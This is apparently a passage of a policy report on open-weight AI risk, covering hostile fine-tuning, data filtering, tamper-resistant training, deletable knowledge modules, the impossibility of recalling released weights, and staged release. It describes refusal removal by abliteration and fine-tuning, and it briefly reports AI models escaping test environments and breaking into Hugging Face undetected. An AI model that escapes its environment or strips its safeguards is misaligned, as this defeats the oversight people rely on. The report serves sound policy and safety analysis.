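The model's hacking ability improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from security contests, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Both it and o3 failed in all five simulated computer networks unless they received hints. The trained model failed because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, and gave up too early on approaches that were working, problems that have little to do with computer security.

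These results date from the summer of 2025, and the finding about hacking is less reassuring now. A year later, GLM-5.3 had overcome many of the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, partly because training methods had improved. Even a worst-case study therefore gives only a lower bound on what a modified model can do, though a higher and more useful one than an ordinary test gives. Wallace and colleagues say that their data were limited and that someone could perhaps get more out of the model by training it on the material OpenAI had left out.

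Other developers were slow to copy OpenAI's approach. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 survey, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling, which it fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. As described, this was milder than OpenAI's testing, because OpenAI also trained its model to be better at the dangerous tasks.

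Researchers have not agreed on how to run such a test. Results can change with the choice of training text, or even with the size of each adjustment to the weights. Researchers also measure the effort an attack takes in different units, including steps, tokens and computing power, which makes their findings hard to compare. Casper and colleagues add that most tests cover only fine-tuning, although merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and compression can also impair a model's safeguards. The hobbyist who compresses Kimi K3 might weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing.

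### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because fine-tuning typically makes only a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leaves the abilities it gained in pretraining intact. A little more training can undo that change and make dangerous knowledge accessible again, but only if the model learned it in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in how much of their training text covered biology that could help someone make a weapon.

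The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list of biological terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to concern dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8.42 percent of the main training set.

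The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions that had harmless answers but covered topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so they first dropped the questions that other models could guess correctly from the answer choices alone. In a harder format, which did not let the models compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense seemed unaffected.

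The researchers then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times longer than models with the best existing defences added after pretraining. Filtering also remained effective when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as an innocent user might, whereas the added defences quickly stopped working.

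The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre chips that would cost something like a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could continue for longer, but they think finding good training material would be harder. The public set of biology questions and documents they used was part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent should be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but much weaker for a government or a well-funded group with its own biologists.

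Models trained on filtered data did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool might look up much of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the agent, but an agent could also help that person understand the papers they find. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, but according to Casper and colleagues, nobody had yet tested whether a lack of knowledge hampers a large model in the same way.

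OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. One likely reason is that a fact that appeared in a thousand documents would still appear in about five hundred after the cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer builds the filter, and complain that model cards rarely give enough detail to tell. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, answered only multiple-choice questions and had no training as assistants or agents. Nobody has published a comparable result for a model the size of Kimi K3.

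### Training a model to resist change

A developer who has already paid for pretraining might prefer a defence it can add afterwards. Several research groups have tried to make finished models resist tampering. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model to make the simulated attack less effective. Another, called circuit breaking, keeps the model's internal activity unchanged for harmless text but scrambles it for harmful text, so that the later layers of the network receive no coherent input.

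Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning have a poor record so far. Their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The results probably differ because developers train against a narrow range of attacks and then test against similar ones.

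Such methods may still be worth combining with filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking made models worse at using a dangerous passage in their prompt, which filtering could not do. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it such a passage. They also tried teaching the models false biology, using scientific documents that another AI had rewritten to include errors. This did not help, and in many cases the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

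Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and ten concern whether a model can withstand modification or how to test this. They do not assume that all ten can be solved. Later training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge once a model has learned them.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering a model's training data limits its knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need help with virology. Training a second, unfiltered model for trusted customers would roughly double the training cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get both from one training run. The consultancy AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

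GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. If x is what enters a layer, the output is

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is present and 0 if it is not. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module work together to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Most of the virology therefore collects in the module. During training on general text, the method occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it. The developer can later delete the virology module and keep the rest.

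The researchers measured the result with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to predict a subject as well as the model under test. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equal, and 0.5 means the test model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. The ratio is more informative than a raw error rate because the last small improvements in prediction take a great deal of training.

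In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's module removed about as much knowledge of that subject as filtering it out of the training data would have, with hardly any loss elsewhere. The method took one training run instead of the five that filtering needed, and it produced sixteen possible versions of the model because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted independently.

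GRAM did even better compared with filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the compute ratio on subjects the model should have lacked was 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled documents through, and 0.60 with GRAM. Once a module has started to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of the knowledge in the unlabelled documents.

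For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and offer the complete model only to vetted customers through hosted access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But a ratio of 0.60 is well above zero, partly because any model that is good at English can predict a fair amount of a virology paper. The advantage over an ordinary model grew as the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, someone deciding whether a release is safe would care about absolute ability, and Roland and colleagues say the larger models were still better than the small ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

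The researchers also tested resistance to attack only lightly, fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, about 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. They also don't know how later training would affect the separation, which is a serious gap now that so much of an agent's ability comes from post-training. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that none of its production models use GRAM and that it is not sure any will.

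### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Much of biology consists of facts discovered by experiment, such as which conditions a procedure needs and what happens if they are wrong. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that a model learns these facts from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning. If so, a developer can remove those documents from the training data with little effect on the model's other abilities. The company accepts that a strong enough model might reconstruct some of the removed knowledge.

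Hacking depends more on skills that a coding agent needs anyway. To find out why a shop's software charges sales tax twice, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the fault is, run something to check, and revise the guess if it is wrong. Finding a security flaw takes the same steps, as does much of the work of exploiting one. Filtering out all the training text that teaches these skills would also remove most of what makes the model useful.

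The experiments with gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 support this view. Specialised training in hacking did little for gpt-oss, whose main problems were poor time management and clumsy use of tools. GLM-5.3 had a great deal of training on long, realistic tasks and became much better at building attacks. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The improvement was at least partly intended, since Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes better cybersecurity performance as one of the company's bets. Z.ai's scores do not show how much of the improvement came from security training.

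A hacking agent also gets much of the information it needs while it works. The code it attacks is usually new to it, and the harness supplies that code along with any documentation. A filtered biology model is in the same position when it is given a passage to read, but a hacking agent normally works this way. Filtering might still remove some specialised knowledge, such as detailed accounts of past attacks. However, defenders learn from those accounts too, and an agent with a browser could look them up.

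GRAM's cybersecurity module does not show that the skill can be separated, because the module learned from research papers and the test measured how well the model predicted more text of the same kind. A model could predict such text badly and still be good at breaking into a server. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive and defensive security among the open questions in filtering research.

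No published method lets a developer release a strong coding agent that is reliably weak at hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

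## Why a release cannot be recalled

Z.ai could spend two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards because the public did not have the weights yet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has far fewer ways to deal with a problem. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can write to the registered owners and repair the cars, but nobody keeps a register of who has copied a model.

Recalling a model means ending its use after people already have it. The developer has to take four separate steps: end official distribution, revoke permission to use the model, get existing copies deleted, and stop agents that are already running. With closed deployment, a provider in effect does all four by switching the model off on its own servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

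A developer that has published weights can still end official distribution by deleting its download page. Its power to revoke permission depends on the licence. Apache 2.0 grants rights that are expressly perpetual and irrevocable, with an exception for patent suits. The MIT License has no clause for revoking permission. Meta's Llama terms let the company terminate the agreement and require deletion, but only for a user who has broken the terms, and Meta would first have to find that user.

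Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can ask platforms to delete a file, but it cannot delete copies on other people's disks or shut down agents running on another company's servers. It could distribute the model with software that contacts the developer for approval before each run. But the weights work in any compatible program, so users could switch to one that skips the check.

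### Attempts to take a model back

The LLaMA leak of 2023 shows that a developer's permission matters little once model weights are public. Meta had intended to share the weights only with approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days. Two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", as Senator Josh Hawley's office reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Meta could not revoke permission from people who got the files through the leak, because it had never given them any.

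Meta tried to get copies of its leaked model weights deleted. In response to its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub acted against 403 linked repositories at once, because Meta had alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. But the weights were also circulating over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another's machines, so there was no central site to delete them from.

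In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had also put it online for customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company kept offering the model after the withdrawal, labelled it experimental, and ran its own toxicity test. Five weeks later, somebody published a version of the smaller WizardLM-2 model with weakened refusals. The hosting company Featherless still listed this version in 2026 (*WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*, 2024).

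Runway removed its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, after it had been public for almost two years. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had earlier identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, wanted models that could still produce child abuse images withdrawn. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) links Stable Diffusion 1.5 in particular to the creation of such images.

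Within about ten days of the removal, an identical copy was on Hugging Face under another account. In late 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for the copy. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it was certainly much smaller, but the model was still in heavy use. When aki0327 reported in a 2025 forum post, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, that the official page would not open and asked for access, someone replied with the address of the copy.

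A similar thing happened in 2025 with VibeVoice, a Microsoft system that turns text into long stretches of realistic speech. Microsoft (2025) published it on 25 August and removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Other users put the weights of the larger version back on Hugging Face.

The most recent case involves GLM-5.3, an agent. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's refusals by finding the small part of its internal activity that triggers them and cancelling it out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still there in November, although users had to accept conditions before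 downloading it. Other people's versions, some also advertised for hacking, were available too. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one. Its content policy bans models designed for unauthorised access, but a model without refusals has many uses, so the platform has to judge what each uploader intended.

Platforms also have different rules. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Nobody counted the copies or their users before and after any of these removals, so their effect on use is unknown. They probably put off some casual users, but in each case anyone who searched for the files could still find them easily.

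Some people now prepare for models to be removed. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers BitTorrent copies of open models that "can never be taken down", with a checksum for each file so that users can confirm it matches the original. The promise of permanence is too strong, because a torrent lasts only as long as somebody keeps sharing it. The site listed one sharer for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which takes up 765 gigabytes.

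A members' network called LibreAGI tries to fix this weakness by giving four times the usual credit to whoever shares the last remaining copy of a model. 박 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, counted 33 entries in the network's catalogue on 30 November, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 were models with their refusals removed. The originals were all still on Hugging Face, so for now the network is only a backup. It is tiny compared with Hugging Face, but one surviving copy is enough for a model to spread again.

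### Flaws found after release

Developers often learn about a model's flaws only after people start using it. Suppose researchers discover that an agent hands over its user's passwords when a web page contains a certain hidden instruction. A provider can start filtering out such instructions the same day and replace the weights once it has trained a better version, without its customers having to do anything.

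If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version. Every holder then has to hear about the problem, download the new files, and check that the new version still works for their purpose. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning. If the maker of a popular derivative has lost interest in it, the derivative may never be corrected.

Ordinary software has the same problem, and many programs get round it by updating themselves. The software that runs a model could do this too, but many people run their own copies because they don't want the model to change without warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts this stability among the benefits of open weights, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such a model as "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate".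 A hospital that has spent months testing one version has good reason to keep it, but a careless company can also keep a version with a known flaw.

People who have a copy of the model will usually want a fix that protects them, if they hear about it, but they have less reason to install one that only protects other people. If a developer releases a version that is better at refusing to write fraudulent emails, the people who write such emails will keep the old version.

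An incident in November 2026 shows that even a fix people want may not reach them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious software or hidden instructions. Hugging Face disabled all five, but by then they had been downloaded more than 2,400 times, and a copy of one remained on another site. The researcher also published a free program that detects the tampering and can rebuild a clean file, but people who downloaded the models still have to find out about it and run it. This problem was relatively easy to fix because the attackers had hidden the material around the weights without changing the weights themselves, whereas correcting a flaw in what a model has learned would require new weights.

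### Agents that no provider can stop

An agent may keep sending messages and changing files for hours or days, whereas an image generator stops once it has produced a picture. Anyone dealing with a harmful agent therefore needs to stop it as well as delete the model. If the model is hosted, the provider can stop the agent by refusing the harness's next request, but on private hardware only someone who controls the machine can stop it.

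A provider's control over a model is of little use if the provider isn't monitoring it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Once they noticed, they could shut the models down because the models were running on OpenAI's own systems. Open-weight agents can escape in a similar way. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) cites researchers who found that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

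Suppose K3 did the same on the server of a small company that had left it running over a weekend. The company could stop it on Monday, if it noticed. Moonshot would have no way to notice and could do nothing if told. If the server's owner were a criminal who had set the agent to work on purpose, the only person able to stop it would not want to.

A bank can freeze the account an agent uses, an email company can close its mailbox, and a data centre can disconnect its rented server. These measures may well stop that agent, but they have to be taken against each agent separately, and the owner can start another from the same weights file.

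### What the ability to withdraw is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer gives up. Suppose a model yields 10 units of benefit a month for ten months, with a 10 percent chance that it also does 30 units of harm a month. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the benefit is 100 units either way and the expected harm is 10 percent of 300, which is 30. The expected value is therefore 70. If the developer can withdraw it after one month, the calculation is

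0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 90 − 2 = 88.

The ability to change course is worth the difference, 18 units. More generally, it is worth

p × (T − t) × (h − b),

where p is the probability that the model is harmful, T is its useful life in months, t is the month after which the developer can withdraw it, and h and b are the monthly harm and benefit. Here that is 0.1 × 9 × 20 = 18. If the harm were smaller than the benefit, withdrawing the model would be a mistake and the ability to do so would be worth nothing.

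Open release can make up the difference by being more useful. If its monthly benefit is 11.8 units instead of 10, its expected value is 118 − 30 = 88, the same as for the model that can be withdrawn. Letting people fine-tune a model and keep their data at home could plausibly add that 18 percent. Even without the extra benefit, open release in this example is much better than no release. It becomes worse than no release only if the chance of harm exceeds one in three, compared with five in six for the model that can be withdrawn.

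The example assumes that the developer notices the harm and acts on it within a month. If that takes five months, the expected value falls from 88 to 80. A single terrible event in the first month would make the ability to withdraw nearly useless. The example also adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same people. In practice, nobody knows the 10 percent figure.

The calculation also leaves out the risk to users that a provider will withdraw a harmless model they depend on, either because it costs too much to run or because a government orders it. If a harmless model has a one in five chance of disappearing after the first month, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 90 = 16.2 units, which cancels almost all of the 18 units gained.

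Finally, the example assumes that withdrawal is either complete or impossible, but in the cases above it was partial. A partial withdrawal can do more harm than good if people who use the model well comply more than those who misuse it. Suppose the developer deletes its page and asks everyone to stop using the model, and this removes 80 percent of the benefit but only 20 percent of the harm. If the model was doing 10 units of good and 30 of harm each month, it now does 2 of good and 24 of harm, so its net monthly effect worsens from minus 20 to minus 22.

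### How far the claim holds

Hardware is the most obvious practical limit on what people can do with a copy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open weights let anyone use a model as they like if they have "access to the needed computing power". Most people would have to rent a server to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and the rental company could cut them off. This is why governments are interested in controls on computing power.

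Using a large model through a host is cheap. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a company network and estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. So expense mainly deters people who want to run the largest models where no host can see them. It probably rules out most hobbyists, but it would not deter a government or a profitable criminal group.

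Hardware costs provide much less protection for smaller models. Pirate Face lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 56 gigabytes and a compressed version at 12 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a good graphics card. This protection will shrink as developers make small models more capable and as chips improve.

A better objection is that many users of the largest models never hold a copy but rely on hosting companies. If the main hosts all dropped a model, much of its use would end within days. For those customers this would be close to a real recall, and it would work well against a flaw that harms users, such as the leaked passwords. But several independent companies would have to agree, and a host may decide to keep the model, as OctoAI did when it went on offering WizardLM-2. People misusing the model would also have the strongest reason to move it to private machines, so the result could resemble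 the partial withdrawal in the example.

Old models also fall out of use. In *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a notice attached to a preserved copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5, ZXC172 describes the model as "several major generational upgrades behind". In the worked example, the value of being able to withdraw the model falls from 18 units to 4 when its useful life is cut from ten months to three.

The inability to recall a model matters less as the model becomes obsolete, but only if its harm fades along with its benefit. The harm may fade for hacking, because defenders repair the flaws an old model can find and attackers move on to newer models. It does not fade for an image generator that makes fake intimate pictures, since the pictures are just as harmful when a better generator exists. The same is true of a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon.

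The last objection is that closed weights may also escape. An employee could leak them, or a foreign intelligence service could steal them, and the developer would have no more control over those copies than over published ones. LLaMA's weights leaked within days even though Meta had restricted access. But that restriction was weak because Meta had sent the files to many outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has far fewer copies to guard.

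If there were a one-in-five chance that theft would immediately turn the closed model in the example into an open one, the expected value would fall from 88 to 84.4, and closed deployment would keep most of its advantage. A thief might also hide the weights from rivals. Fewer people could then misuse them than after a public release, but the developer might never learn of the theft.

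## What staged release can and cannot achieve

A developer that cannot take its weights back has good reason to learn as much as it can before publishing them. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, basing the decision at each step on what it has learned so far.

OpenAI used the term "staged release" for GPT-2 in 2019. It published four versions over nine months: one with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to the OpenAI report quoted in *Staged release*, a forum post on the practice, in May it also published text generated by all four versions, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text and check the output for bias. Researchers could therefore study the full model's output six months before they could run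 it.

OpenAI could not undo any of these steps, since it published weights each time, but each version was only somewhat stronger than the one before. Developers now usually stage access to a single model. They may open it to a few users first or leave out features such as fine-tuning. The forum post's author doubted that this achieves much when a new model is only slightly better than existing ones, or when the developer already tests and monitors its models well. The author also thought that no developer yet did both well, and that staging would matter more once small improvements could enable catastrophic misuse.

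### The stages Thinking Machines proposed

In 2026 Thinking Machines described stages for developers that hope to publish their model weights eventually. The first is early hosted access for defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, who use the model to look for flaws in their own products. The company compares this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair. The developer learns how the model performs on real software as well as on benchmarks. The developer can close any account, but cannot take back flaws the model has already found or attack code it has already written.

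Next, vetted defenders get access to hosted fine-tuning, so they can build tools that detect and block attacks. The developer sees the training data and can observe how easily the model's safeguards fail. Thinking Machines accepts that a customer who can fine-tune a model can do more harm with it than one who can only send it prompts. But the provider can still revoke access, as long as the customer cannot download the modified weights.

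Safety researchers need vetted access to the weights themselves to look inside the model and change it. By studying open models, researchers have found that odd strings of tokens can get past refusals and that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They can also test the limits of what a model can do in a dangerous field. The developer can end their access at any time if they work on its machines, but if it sends them the files, it has only a contract to rely on, as Meta did with LLaMA.

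The next stage is monitored public access. The developer sees what a much larger and less carefully chosen group tries to do with the model, including which tricks get past the filters, and keeps all the controls of a hosted service. Once it publishes the weights, it learns only from what others choose to report, and it can no longer withdraw the model.

Thinking Machines wants the developer to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, which may mean staying at that stage instead of moving automatically towards publication. A model that is too risky to open this year could become safe to open later, once defenders have repaired the systems it could attack. The company admits that defenders need access to capable models to build defences, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It also wants the stages to move fast, so that what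 defenders learn is still useful when newer models arrive.

### Sorting models into tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose sorting models into tiers by risk. Most models could remain openly available. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. Their examples of such restricted access are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share genetic and medical data only with approved researchers and require them to keep it secure. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the raw weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

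The two proposals use many of the same kinds of access, but differ in who sets the rules. Under the Thinking Machines plan, the developer judges the evidence. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They also recommend safety cases, which AISI uses. In a safety case, a developer states exactly what it claims about a model's safety, presents its evidence, and explains how that evidence supports the claim.

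A shared threshold would stop a company from being lenient with itself in order to launch, but agreeing on one would take longer. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that formal standards bodies move slowly compared with AI. Credential checks and sandboxes also cost money for as long as a model stays in a restricted tier, whereas a developer that publishes weights can leave the running costs to others.

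### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. It gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could prepare their defences first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the project as worth more than $100 million.

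The model changed while access was still restricted. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Evidence from the first weeks of a staged release can therefore be out of date by the time the developer has to decide on the next stage.

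Anthropic widened access in June by offering the next model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. That month the US government also ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic could narrow access this way because it had kept the weights.

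Glasswing partners that had used Mythos Preview since April had about seven months before anyone could download a model of roughly that strength. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on a set of simulated attacks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). How much the partners gained depends on how many flaws they repaired and how many of their customers installed the repairs. The number of flaws discovered does not measure either.

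### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai intended to publish the weights it was holding back. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the weights would follow in about two weeks, after it completed security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Selected launch partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights.

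Some of the stages overlapped. Z.ai was already selling hosted access to GLM-5.3 while the weights were private, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the same period, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT License. It limited access to its strongest model and released a weaker one first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

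Z.ai described three kinds of safeguard to Reuters: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, as does the "trusted access" programme that was meant to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model. People later modified it to produce the abliterated versions on Hugging Face.

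eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that on the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The list was the most visible result of the staged release, but it came out before the two-week delay began, and Z.ai credited its GLM models in general for the discoveries. The delay mainly gave the software's maintainers a little more time to act.

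Z.ai also started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects and gives them access to a model for defensive work. That help could continue after the release, and may matter more than two extra weeks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes benchmark scores but no results from the safety testing, so it does not show what the partners found or whether the safeguards improved.

On 17 August, soon after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no date for lifting the restriction. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed providers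 for such tools.

### How long defenders have before open models catch up

Even if the developer of an open-weight model releases it without delay, defenders may already have had a closed model of similar ability for months. The capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of this lag for hacking, which was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

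AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a compiled file does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security training, and eight called for at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI left out 26 of its newer tasks to compare the results with those of earlier models.

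The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview also attacked. It has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, whereas on the narrow tasks it matched models only four months older.

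The open models were also cheaper. An attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the actual costs may have differed.

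AISI trusts the result from the narrow tasks more than the one from the simulated networks, because it had only a few networks. When a model got stuck in one, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The July study also could not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

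By December it was clear that they could. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security and concluded that the lag had broadly held. On the easiest, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin, a difference too small to mean much. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, but Mythos 5 did not. Neither could break into the hardest network, although two newer closed models from OpenAI had. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

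Other researchers have used different tests to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. Epoch AI also measures general ability, where the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also measures general ability, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

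| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | just under 7 months |
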